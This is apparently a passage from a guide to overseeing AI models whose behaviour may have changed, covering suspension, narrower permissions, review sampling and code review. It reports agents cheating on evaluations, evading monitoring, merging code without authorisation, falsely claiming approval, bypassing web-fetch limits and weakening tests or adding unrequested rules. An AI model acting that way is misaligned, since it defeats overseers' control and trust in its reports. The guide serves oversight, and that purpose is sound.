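On these figures, a user of Fable 5.2 who moved to Astra with Schirano's add-on would see about a fifth as much cheating, while one who moved to Neon would see about twice as much. The second difference, between 4 and 8 per cent, could easily be chance, since Faisal gives the margin of error for Opus 5.5 as 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The results at the bottom of the table are not open to the same doubt. Google moved some customers to a model there without their choosing it when it redirected gemini-3.7-flash requests in October.

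The models' ranking also depends on what the test measures. In Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest. A firm whose agent opens emails from strangers might care more about that result. Neither test measures ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a balance sheet, which a model that never cheats can still make.

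Switching to another model will not remove cheating altogether. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat, and the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

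Scores from safety tests may also differ from what a customer sees in daily work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test improved the results considerably if the stated purpose was right and worsened them considerably if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real situations was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. Gray Swan's rates may therefore be too high for real work by a different amount for each model, which could change the order among models with similar scores. A buyer can use the table to rule out the worst candidates, but should choose among the rest with its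 own fixed test set.

### Narrower permissions and suspension

Narrowing permissions means preventing an agent from taking certain actions, such as sending email, deleting files or changing live systems. The agent can still propose these actions for a person to carry out. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives a reason to enforce these limits with technical controls. Zhang's team at the research organisation Transluce studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2 per cent and severe misrepresentation of success in about 2 per cent. Some agents merged changes into the main version of the code without authorisation, or falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. If the code repository requires a named person's approval for every merge, neither kind of agent can merge its changes without that approval, whatever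 caused the behaviour. This requirement doesn't catch errors in written work, such as a wrong growth rate in a report.

Anthropic used this response on its own agents in October 2026, when it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported. The decision followed four kinds of behaviour described in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic cut off access even though it judged that the cases had minimal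 real-world impact. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) adds that access will stay off until the company is confident that it can control its agents.

The link-shortening cases suggest why Anthropic chose such a blunt measure. Claude found a way around the fetching tool's existing limits, and an agent with no connection at all has far fewer ways to evade restrictions. The measure covers only Anthropic's own evaluations, so customers have to decide whether their agents need the open web.

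Suspending a model works whatever the cause of the change, but it also stops the model's good work. A suspension can be partial. After Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped the riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August 2026 it had restarted most of those environments as new protections became ready, while some of the riskiest were still waiting for a person to examine them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also paused some model work over safety concerns. A bank could likewise suspend a model for payments and keep using it to draft letters.

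### What the developer and the law can impose

Customers do not always get to choose, because the developer may restrict the model or shut it down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five kinds of action a developer can take when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous: barring certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its abilities or features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting it down. The paper is about catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, but developers can use the same tools for smaller problems.

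O'Brien and colleagues include under shutdown the withdrawal of one or more earlier versions along with the current one, when nobody knows whether going back would solve the problem. A customer who plans to fall back on last year's model could then lose both on the same day. They also expected shutdowns to become harder as more businesses came to depend on a model. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before either had many users. Three years later Anthropic took Fable 5 out of service for almost three weeks in the month of its release. An organisation therefore needs a tested alternative, or people who can still do the work by hand, even if it never intends to suspend a model itself.

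Several of the milder corrections would look to a customer like an unexplained change in behaviour. If a developer shortens the context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once), the model starts to lose the beginning of long documents. A new output filter can remove part of an answer. O'Brien and colleagues recommended telling customers about corrections and agreeing on fallbacks with them in advance.

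The law can also require suspension. Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act applies to organisations that use high-risk AI systems, for example to screen job applicants or assess whether a person should get credit. They must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the supervisory authority without undue delay. This duty applies even if they don't know the cause, and extra review does not satisfy it. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most coding, company valuations and contract summaries fall outside the high-risk category.

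### A rule for choosing

In most cases, a team that is free to choose can decide by asking whether a person can check the output before it takes effect, whether the effect can be undone, and whether qualified reviewers are available.

If qualified reviewers are available and can check the output in time, extra review is enough to keep the model in use. Without such review, the organisation can still carry on if the output's effects can be undone, using narrower permissions, a rollback or another model and correcting errors afterwards. If such review is unavailable and the effects are irreversible, the organisation should suspend the model for that work. Narrower permissions can sometimes make timely review possible. For example, if an agent saves its emails to clients as drafts instead of sending them directly, a reviewer can check them first.

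Most agent errors seem to be reversible. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model rated 79 per cent of them as causing no real damage or a recoverable loss, 17 per cent as costly to repair, and 3.4 per cent as irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users can only report harm they have noticed, so the true mix may be worse. Still, the figures fit the idea that suspension should usually be limited to particular kinds of work.

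Extra review is enough, for example, at a law firm that uses a model to summarise 40 contracts a week for a client who is buying a company. Each summary waits in a folder until a lawyer releases it, so there is time to check it. The client will not sign for a month, so the firm can still correct a summary after sending it. The firm has associates who know this kind of contract. Checking each summary against its contract takes about 45 minutes, or 30 hours a week, which is most of one associate's time. Switching to another model would require a round of testing, and the associate would have to check the new model's summaries just as closely.

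Extra review would not work for a bank that lets a model decide which instant payments to release and which to block as likely fraud. Under EU rules the money must reach the recipient within ten seconds, and the sender's bank generally cannot take it back without the recipient's consent. No reviewer can act in that time, and holding every payment for approval would end the instant service. A rollback or another model might help eventually, but until the bank has tested the replacement, it has no more reason to trust it than the current model. The bank should suspend the model and return to its older, rule-based fraud filter, so that payments can continue, though the filter will probably block more honest ones.

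The rule's one weakness is that reviewers never catch everything. If a single missed error would be intolerable, having reviewers with enough time does not by itself justify continuing.

### The case against extra review

In November 2026, a bank using Claude had little evidence that the model's behaviour had changed, so critics of extra review could argue that rereading sound reports would take its analysts away from known problems. This is a good argument against reviewing everything for months, but a weaker one against a few weeks of closer reading of the riskiest work, because extra review is easy to reverse. If the behaviour turns out not to have changed, the bank has lost some working time, whereas a hasty change of model could leave it with more errors than before.

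Delay is a more serious objection. If a team receives 100 outputs a week and can check only 80, the queue grows by 20 a week and reaches 80 after four weeks. For some work, the wait does more damage than the errors would. If a fix for a known software vulnerability waits three days for review, the vulnerability stays open for those three days, and attackers may already be using it. Such work should go to the front of the queue or follow another route. Extra review also costs wages, and whether it is worth the money depends on how often the model errs and how much damage each error does.

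Extra review can also give false assurance, because managers may assume a reviewed report is correct and drop the doubts that led to the review. Even specialists can dismiss a real problem after a specific warning, and someone reading a polished memo has no such warning. Anthropic found that its automated monitors had flagged flawed training environments, but in some cases the people checking the flags dismissed them as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

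W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who shaped modern quality control, offered a deeper objection. Any stable process produces some defects by chance. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986) Deming warned against adjusting such a process after each defect, which is known as tampering, and used a funnel to show why. An operator aims the funnel at a point on a table and drops marbles through it. Each marble comes to rest a little way off, by a random distance e. If the operator leaves the funnel alone, the misses have a variance (a measure of spread) of σ². Suppose the operator instead moves the funnel after every drop to compensate for the last miss. The next marble then lands at

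new miss = e(now) − e(last time),

and because the two random distances are independent, their variances add up to 2σ². The well-meant corrections have doubled the variance and made the typical miss about 41 per cent larger.

This mistake is easy to make with AI work. A model that errs in 2 per cent of 500 outputs a week makes ten errors on average, but in most weeks the number will vary between about four and sixteen by chance alone. A manager who sees six errors one week and fourteen the next may well rewrite the prompt, even though the model has not changed.

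Checking more outputs is not in itself tampering, because it doesn't change the model, the prompt or later outputs, just as measuring where the marbles land doesn't move the funnel. Deming also told manufacturers to stop depending on inspection for quality, since it removes defects without preventing them, but this was advice about running a factory permanently. He recommended inspecting every item where defects were frequent and expensive enough.

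Rewriting prompts is different, because it changes the process. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured the effect by giving 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts: an ordinary one, one that forbade cheating, and one that also listed the prohibited behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 per cent under the ordinary prompt to 8.5 per cent under the strictest. But in four models a stricter prompt increased cheating, and the cheating that remained shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure. A new prompt can therefore be a large improvement on average and still make a particular customer's model worse. A manager who adds a line to the prompt after one bad memo has nothing like Kouremetis's audit of 1,518 individual runs, and so cannot tell whether the change helped.

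Extra review makes tampering more tempting, because reviewers find more errors when they read more outputs. Suppose the model makes its usual ten errors a week and reviewers find 80 per cent of the errors in what they read. If the share of outputs they read rises from 10 to 60 per cent, they will find about five errors a week instead of about one. Staff who watch that number will think the model is getting worse and start to change things. They should instead divide the errors found by the outputs checked, separately for each kind of work, since the riskiest outputs may always have contained more errors. Reviewers can correct each faulty output at once, but should log the error and leave the prompt alone until a pattern appears. If the pattern justifies a new prompt, staff should try it on the fixed test set first and record the date they introduce it, because error rates from before and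 after that date come from different processes.

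## Deciding which outputs to check, and how many

The right share of outputs to review depends on how often the model errs, how many of those errors a reviewer finds and how much harm an error does. Many firms instead pick a round percentage, such as 10 or 20. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* argues that a percentage means little apart from the decision it applies to.

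### How many errors escape

The expected number of escaped errors is

escaped errors = N × p × (1 − c × r),

where N is the number of outputs, p the error rate, c the catch rate and r the coverage. The model produces N × p faulty outputs. A reviewer reads a given faulty output with probability r and then notices the error with probability c, so review removes a share c × r of the errors. The formula assumes that reviewers pick outputs without regard to risk and that a faulty output contains one error that matters.

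If a company's model produces 1,000 outputs a week and 2 per cent of them contain an error, there are 20 errors a week. If staff read a quarter of the outputs and find 70 per cent of the errors in them, 20 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.25) = 16.5 errors a week go undetected.

If the error rate doubles to 4 per cent, 33 errors escape each week. To get back to 16.5, the company has to review about 84 per cent of outputs, found by solving 40 × (1 − 0.7 × r) = 16.5, where r is the share reviewed. At 15 minutes an output, review time rises from about 63 to 210 hours a week. The increase is this large because review has to remove 23.5 errors a week instead of 3.5, nearly seven times as many, while each check finds only twice as many errors on average as before.

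Reviewers would still miss 12 errors if they read all 1,000 outputs. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, calls this non-sampling risk, meaning that an auditor can examine every item and still not recognise a misstatement. If the error rate rises above 5.5 per cent, reviewers who catch 70 per cent of errors cannot keep the number they miss to 16.5, even by reading every output. The catch rate may also fall when staff have three times as much to read.

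### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a reviewer costs $80 an hour, so a 15-minute check costs $20, and that checks remove 70 per cent of the errors in the outputs reviewed. At an error rate of 4 per cent, a check removes 0.04 × 0.7 = 0.028 errors on average, so removing one error costs $20 / 0.028, or about $714. At the old error rate of 2 per cent, removing one error cost about $1,429.

Raising coverage from 25 to 84 per cent adds 589 checks a week, which cost about $11,800. If an escaped error costs the company $2,000 on average, avoiding 16.5 errors saves $33,000, more than the extra checks cost. At $500 an error, it saves $8,250, and the company loses money on the extra checks. The cost per error should include only what the company saves by finding the error early, since someone has to correct it either way.

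Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, does a similar calculation in minutes. In one example, a reader needs five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, correcting it takes ten minutes, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. The first minute of reading finds an existing error about one time in five, and each error found saves 590 minutes. That minute is worth spending only if the error rate times 590 / 5 is more than one, so on these figures a model with an error rate below 0.85 per cent is not worth checking.

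Checking only some outputs makes sense because some errors do far more harm than others. If all outputs were alike, either every check would be worth doing or none would, and the company would have no reason to stop at 84 per cent.

### Ranking the outputs

Staff can rank outputs by how much harm an error would do, whether they could undo it, how soon the output takes effect and whether an automatic check exists. The first two factors determine the loss per error. The third sets the deadline for human review. An automatic check, such as software tests or a script that recalculates totals, leaves fewer errors for a person to find.

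| Output | Harm from an error | Can staff undo it? | Time before effect | Automatic check | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation for a bid | Very large | Not after signing | Days | Partial: a script can recalculate totals | Every one, before release |
| Change to access rights on a live system | Large | Yes, but an intruder may already have got in | Minutes | Partial | Hold each change until someone has checked it |
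| Summary of a contract for a deal next month | Large | Until the deal closes | Weeks | None | Every one, earliest deadline first |
| Code for an internal tool | Small | Yes | Hours | Good tests | Tests, plus a random sample |
| Notes of a routine meeting | Small | Yes | Hours | None | Random sample |

An automatic check gives less assurance if it relies on the model under suspicion, because any change in the model's behaviour may affect its reviews as well as its code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47 per cent said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

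Ranking outputs by impact can save more money than adding review hours. Suppose that an error costs $9,000 in each of the company's 200 high-impact weekly outputs and $250 in each of the other 800. If the error rate is 4 per cent in both groups, the average cost per error is still $2,000.

| Plan | Hours a week | Escaped errors | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 outputs chosen at random | 62.5 | 33 | $66,000 |
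| 839 outputs chosen at random | 210 | 16.5 | $33,000 |
| All 200 high-impact outputs and 50 of the others | 62.5 | 33 | $29,250 |

The targeted plan lets through as many errors as the 250 random checks, but only 2.4 of them are in high-impact work. It takes less than a third as long as the 210-hour plan and leaves a smaller loss. A check on a high-impact output saves $252 on average, while one on an ordinary output saves $7 and costs $20. The company still needs to check some ordinary outputs to find out how often the model makes errors in them.

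For agents, the steps where a mistake would do the most harm may be few enough for a person to approve each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls without seeing the rest of each customer's system, so the figure is rough. A harmless-looking step can also lead to an irreversible one, for example when an agent calculates the wrong amount and pays it ten steps later.

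Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a more formal ranking. Their score is

review value = chance of error × ease of correction × impact / cost of review.

The test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, with enough capacity to review 144 (20 per cent). Random review left 80 per cent of the wrong answers unread. Ranking by the chance of error alone left 60.5 per cent, and ranking by the full score left 60 per cent, the minimum possible with 144 checks and 360 wrong answers. However, the full score picked about 102 wrong answers that the reviewer could correct directly from the source, compared with about 43 when ranking by the chance of error alone.

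But in a breakdown of one run, Park and colleagues' full score selected none of the answers that exaggerated the scope of a finding, because such answers are hard to correct. During extra review, ease of correction should count for less than it does in their score, since a reviewer who can't correct a misleading report can still stop it from going out. Half the answers in their test were wrong, far more than in most offices, so the percentages won't apply there.

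### Why some checks should be random

Errors found in targeted checks are a poor guide to the rest of the work. The FRC, the UK's audit regulator, distinguishes between examining all items, selecting specific items and sampling, and only sampling supports conclusions about items that nobody has read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends that auditors choose most cases by importance and signs of risk, to find rare problems sooner, and some at random, to follow trends.

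Suppose reviewers using the targeted plan find 12 errors in the 200 high-impact outputs and one in the 50 ordinary ones. Dividing 13 errors by 250 checks gives 5.2 per cent, which is too high because high-impact work makes up four-fifths of the checks but only a fifth of the output. Weighting each group's rate by its share of the output gives 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.8%. Reviewers find only 70 per cent of errors, so the estimated error rate is 2.8 / 0.7 = 4 per cent. This estimate is rough because, with one error found in 50 ordinary outputs, the rate at which reviewers would find errors in ordinary work could be anywhere from almost zero to about 11 per cent.

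A wrong estimate of the error rate can let errors through. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review business briefs, 30 per cent of which contained a wrong figure, with a tool for looking up the original accounts. When Lijo gave the model the true rate, it caught every wrong figure. When Lijo said the rate was 3 per cent, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment did not test human reviewers, but a manager who uses last month's error rate to decide how many outputs to check could make the same mistake.

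A random sample can also show whether the ranking works. If it turns up serious errors in outputs ranked at the bottom, staff need to change the ranking. *PairAudit* (2026) tested this idea on records of network attacks, where new kinds of attack can make an old ranking unreliable. In one comparison, adopting a new ranking straight away led to 863 corrections, while using part of the same review budget to test it first led to 1,097.

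For the sample to be random, every output must have a known chance of selection. An earlier version of the PCAOB standard adds that the sample should ideally cover the whole period. Reviewers who check only the first 50 outputs on Monday morning may miss a fault that appears only when the vendor's servers are busy. A program should draw the sample after the model has finished the work, so that neither staff nor the model can prepare those outputs more carefully. *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), recommends writing down the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. Setting the tolerance in advance makes it harder for a manager to dismiss a week of poor results.

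### What a sample without errors proves

Sometimes reviewers find nothing wrong in the random sample. If each output has an independent chance p of containing an error, the chance that all n outputs are free of errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

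When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

By the rule of three, finding no errors in 300 random outputs gives 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. At any higher rate, a sample of that size would contain at least one error more than 95 per cent of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might assume its risk is zero. They credit the formula to Hanley and say it applies only to samples of more than 30 cases.

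The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 70 per cent, the probability that they find an error in a given output is 0.7 × p, and the upper limit on p becomes 3 / (0.7 × 300), or about 1.4 per cent.

In the running example, if the error rate were still 2 per cent, reviewers would notice about four errors in 300 outputs and would find none only about 1.5 per cent of the time. The rule is therefore most useful for rare and serious errors, such as an invented court decision or a deleted client file. If reviewers find one error, the three in the rule becomes about 4.7, and if they find two, it becomes about 6.3. One noticed error in 300 outputs puts the limit at 4.7 / (0.7 × 300), or about 2.2 per cent.

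At 50 random checks a week, a sample of 300 takes six weeks. A company that wants the answer in a month needs 75 a week. It can combine the weekly samples only if the model stayed the same throughout, which is doubtful during a period of unexplained change. Lijo calculates that a company needs an even larger sample before it can stop checking a model altogether. It would have to find no errors in 352 drafts to show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below the 0.85 per cent in the earlier example.

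*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule also becomes too pessimistic when someone combines several of its results. Suppose a firm checks 75 outputs in each of four equally common kinds of work, finds no errors and assumes its reviewers catch every error. The upper limit on the error rate for each kind is 4 per cent. The limit for the overall rate is below 1 per cent, not 4, because it rests on all 300 clean outputs, but this does not rule out a rate of 3 per cent in one of the four kinds.

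### When to slow the flow of outputs

Even a good ranking may leave more high-impact work than reviewers can handle. They can then read only part of it, read everything faster, or ask the model for less work. In the earlier case, all 1,000 outputs carry the same risk, the error rate is 4 per cent and a 15-minute reading finds 70 per cent of errors. The company would need 210 hours a week but has 100.

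How many errors a reviewer finds in a hurried check depends on how the catch rate rises with time. Lijo assumes that each minute of search cuts the chance of missing an error by the same proportion. The catch rate after t minutes is then 1 − 0.3^(t/15), so a reviewer finds 38 per cent of errors in six minutes and 70 per cent in 15. But a reviewer of a long contract may need five minutes just to open the sources and understand the task. If the search only starts then, and the reviewer still finds 70 per cent of errors in 15 minutes overall, they find just 11 per cent in a six-minute check.

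| How the company uses 100 hours | Outputs released | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks 400 outputs for 15 minutes each | 1,000 | 70% | 28.8 |
| Checks every output for 6 minutes, searching at once | 1,000 | 38% | 24.7 |
| Checks every output for 6 minutes, 5 of them spent on preparation | 1,000 | 11% | 35.5 |
| Releases only 400 outputs and checks each for 15 minutes | 400 | 70% | 12.0 |

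For short outputs, checking everything quickly is better than reading some of it carefully, because reviewers find the most errors in the first few minutes. Similarly, Lijo's AI reviewers caught 32 per cent of the planted errors with one lookup, and two more lookups added only 16 percentage points. For long documents, hurrying can be worse than leaving 600 outputs unread. In both cases, releasing fewer outputs lets through far fewer errors per 1,000.

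Slowing down means that 600 outputs have to wait. Compared with careful checks on 400 of 1,000 outputs, it prevents 24 errors a week, worth $48,000 at $2,000 each, or $80 for every postponed output. It is therefore worthwhile if a postponement costs the company less than about $80 on average. Postponing summaries for a deal that closes in two months may easily cost less than that, while postponing answers to waiting customers may not. Staff should postpone the least urgent work first. They will still have to check most of it later, so slowing down helps most if the company finds the cause of the change in the meantime or discovers that it can do without some of the outputs.

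The company has to slow the flow of work by limiting what it asks the model to do, for example by capping the number of code changes an agent may propose in a day. Otherwise unread work will pile up and staff will be tempted to skim it. Many software teams are already close to having more code than they can review. In the survey that Kerner describes, half the respondents said developers were submitting at least 25 per cent more code changes than before they adopted AI tools, and 45 per cent called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

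Amazon slowed some of its work in March 2026, after failures on its shopping site that reportedly lost it millions of orders. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes stricter reviews, additional approvals and more documentation for changes to about 335 critical systems, such as ordering and payments. Amazon called this "controlled friction" in an internal note, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. It is unclear whether the measure was a response to AI errors. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, when an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It also denies that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI. But the reported measure covered only the systems where failures were most expensive and had a fixed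 end date, and both features suit extra review.

### Going back over delivered work

Checking work from before the first complaint can take a long time. If the error rate in the running example doubled four weeks ago, 132 errors have already escaped, twice the usual number. Reviewers would need 750 hours to read the 3,000 unchecked outputs, and they would find 84 of the 120 errors in them. The company therefore has to rank old work too. A valuation for an unsigned deal and code that has not yet reached customers belong near the top, because staff can still correct them.

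Medical laboratories regularly measure control samples with known values, much as an AI team runs its fixed test set. When a control fails, *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* says the laboratory should assess every result since the last successful control. For an AI model, the change probably began no earlier than the last normal run of the fixed test set, provided the set could have caught it. If there is no such run, staff can look for a new version name, an entry in the vendor's changelog, or a sudden shift in the logs, such as in the length of answers or the number of steps an agent takes. If these point to different dates, staff should check outputs from the earliest plausible date onward.

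Laboratories then retest stored samples to narrow down when the fault began. *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* describes how they work backwards from the failure in batches of ten until a whole batch needs no correction, which roughly marks the start of the fault. Batches of ten are large enough when a faulty machine spoils most results. A hospital laboratory in Dallas had such a fault when an analyser began to overstate magnesium in patients' blood. Staff retested 93 samples on another machine and found 59 results wrong by more than the permitted 15 per cent (Berihun, Jaleta and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Numbers*).

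AI errors are usually much rarer. At an error rate of 4 per cent, ten outputs in a row will contain no errors 66 per cent of the time, so reviewers would probably stop at the first batch. Larger batches alone do not solve the problem, because the model also made errors before the change and a large batch would seldom be clean in any period. Reviewers should instead look for the new kind of error, such as a missing termination clause. If that error occurs in 2 per cent of outputs and reviewers notice 70 per cent of cases, the rule of three gives a batch of 3 / (0.02 × 0.7), or about 214. If a script can recognise the error, it can search the whole archive without batches.

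If reviewers must do the search, they can save time by repeatedly halving the period. They check a batch from the middle of the suspect weeks, then search the earlier half if the batch contains the new error and the later half if it doesn't. Checking three batches this way narrows eight weeks to one. This works only for a fault that started once and stayed. In spring 2026, for example, Claude Code had six normal days before its third fault. A customer who searched backwards from 18 April and stopped at the first clean batch would have missed everything that went wrong in March. Staff should also test a few batches from before the apparent start.

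Reviewers can have another model repeat the old tasks, much as the Dallas laboratory used a second machine, and start with the outputs on which the two models disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct result than it is for blood tests, because different models can make the same mistake.

The Dallas case also shows how much a look-back depends on judging harm. Of the 59 wrong results, 47 were too low to need urgent attention even with the error, and after reading the patients' charts the laboratory recommended follow-up for only one person. It still corrected all 59 results and told the doctors. Some of the errors were avoidable, because one technologist had suspended testing on the machine and another operator restarted it by mistake. An organisation that puts a hold on some of its AI work should enforce the hold in software, so that a colleague who missed the message can't release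 the work.

When reviewers find an error in delivered work, the firm has to tell the recipient. The Croatian *National recommendations of the Working Group for Postanalytics* require laboratories to withdraw a wrong report immediately, inform the doctor responsible, label both the withdrawn and the corrected version, and record the event. A firm can do the same with a faulty memo, since a client who receives only a new version may go on using the old one.

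## Checking code

Code is easier to check automatically than most AI work, because a computer can run it. Most projects have tests, small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Tests take little effort to repeat, but each one covers only a case that somebody thought of. An agent that writes both the code and its tests can miss the same case in both. While the organisation has doubts about the model, a person therefore needs to check whether the code does what the user asked for.

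Agents usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed edits that someone must approve before it joins the main version of the project. Review software shows the lines added and removed next to the agent's summary.

### Starting from the request

Before opening the change or the agent's summary, the reviewer should read the original request and write five to ten lines on what the software should do after the change. These notes should include a few inputs with their expected results, at least one awkward case, and anything that must stay the same. If the request is too vague for this, the reviewer should ask the person who made it, because the agent will have had to guess at the same points.

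The order matters because a reviewer who reads the code first tends to accept the agent's interpretation of the task and check only whether the code carries it out. The agent's summary can mislead in the same way. In the Keeper complaint, the agent appears to have undone a requested change without reporting it. A reviewer with the request written down would have looked for that change and found it missing.

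The reviewer then compares the notes with the code change. For each line of the notes, they look for the code that does it and for a test that would fail if the code were missing. A line with no matching code is an omission, which overcaution typically produces. For each edit, they look for the line of the notes that makes it necessary. Many edits with no such line are harmless, such as a clearer variable name, but the reviewer should understand why each one is there or take it out.

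Next, the reviewer runs the software on the inputs from the notes. The agent should not see these inputs beforehand, since it could write code that handles them and little else. If the reviewer finds an error, they log its type and send the change back. They should check the corrected version against the full notes, because a correction can break something that worked before.

### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

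Suppose a company asks an agent to add to its monthly report the total in euros of all unpaid invoices, including those in other currencies. The agent writes this Python function and a test for it.

```python
def unpaid_total(invoices, rates):
    total = 0
    for inv in invoices:
        if inv.paid or inv.currency not in rates:
            continue
        total += inv.amount * rates[inv.currency]
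    return round(total, 2)

def test_unpaid_total():
    invoices = [Invoice(100, "EUR", paid=False),
                Invoice(200, "USD", paid=False),
                Invoice(50, "EUR", paid=True)]
    assert unpaid_total(invoices, {"EUR": 1, "USD": 0.9}) == 280
```

The test contains two unpaid invoices, for €100 and $200, and one paid invoice that should be left out of the total. At 0.9 euros to the dollar, the correct total is €280. The function returns €280, so the test passes.

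The fault is the condition after "or", which makes the function skip every invoice whose currency is missing from the table of exchange rates. Nobody asked for this rule, and the agent may have added it to stop the report from crashing. If customers owe €400,000, including the equivalent of €60,000 in Swiss francs, and the table has no rate for francs, the report will show €340,000 without warning. Without the extra condition, the program would have stopped with an error and someone would have added the rate.

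Many teams also use a tool that records which lines of code the tests run. It would show no gap here, because the paid invoice in the test already runs the `continue` line that drops the francs. But a reviewer who had written "every unpaid invoice counts, whatever its currency" would probably wonder what happens to a currency without a rate. Adding one invoice in francs to the test would show them in a minute.

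### Five kinds of change to look for

A reviewer who compares the notes with the change can still miss small edits in a long list, so they should search separately for five kinds of edit that often do harm without making a test fail.

| What to look for | Why the tests may still pass | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rules nobody requested | The agent wrote the tests with the same rule in mind | Search for new conditions, limits and early exits, and find the part of the request that needs each one |
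| Removed or weakened tests | A deleted test cannot fail | Run the old tests on the new code |
| Changed defaults | Tests often set every option themselves | Compare the old and new default values; run the software with no options set |
| Excluded data | Test data is small and tidy | Count the records that go in and come out, using real data |
| New dependencies (outside packages that the code relies on) | The package works on the day of the test | Compare the lists of packages; ask whether the project already has something that does the job |

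Running the old tests takes the least effort. If one fails, either the user asked for a different result or the agent has broken something, and the reviewer should note which. A weakened test is harder to spot than a deleted one. For example, an agent might widen the permitted error from 0.01 to 10, or change a test so that it checks only that the function returns an answer, not that the answer is right. If a test looks doubtful, the reviewer can break the code on purpose, say by making the function return zero, and see whether the test fails.

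A new default can affect everyone who has never changed the setting. Anthropic made such a change in March 2026, when it lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code. Counting is often an easy way to detect excluded data. If 1,000 invoices are unpaid and the total includes only 940, someone has to account for the other 60. A new package is worth questioning even when it works well, because its owners can change it later. Checking it for known vulnerabilities is part of the security review.

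### How much work one change may contain

This procedure is manageable for a change of 50 lines, but agents now take on much larger tasks. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

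A reviewer who spends 15 minutes checking a 27-hour task has to judge 108 minutes of skilled work per minute. By definition, the model fails about half of its attempts at tasks of that length. METR can also check the answers to its tasks, but for a request such as "make the billing system easier to maintain", the reviewer has to decide what counts as success.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says that AI writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer the work or contribute to it. That person can tell the reviewer what they wanted and where the agent went wrong. For the other 12 per cent or so, the reviewer may be the first person to think about the change in any detail. The 88 per cent figure measures human involvement and does not show how many changes contain errors.

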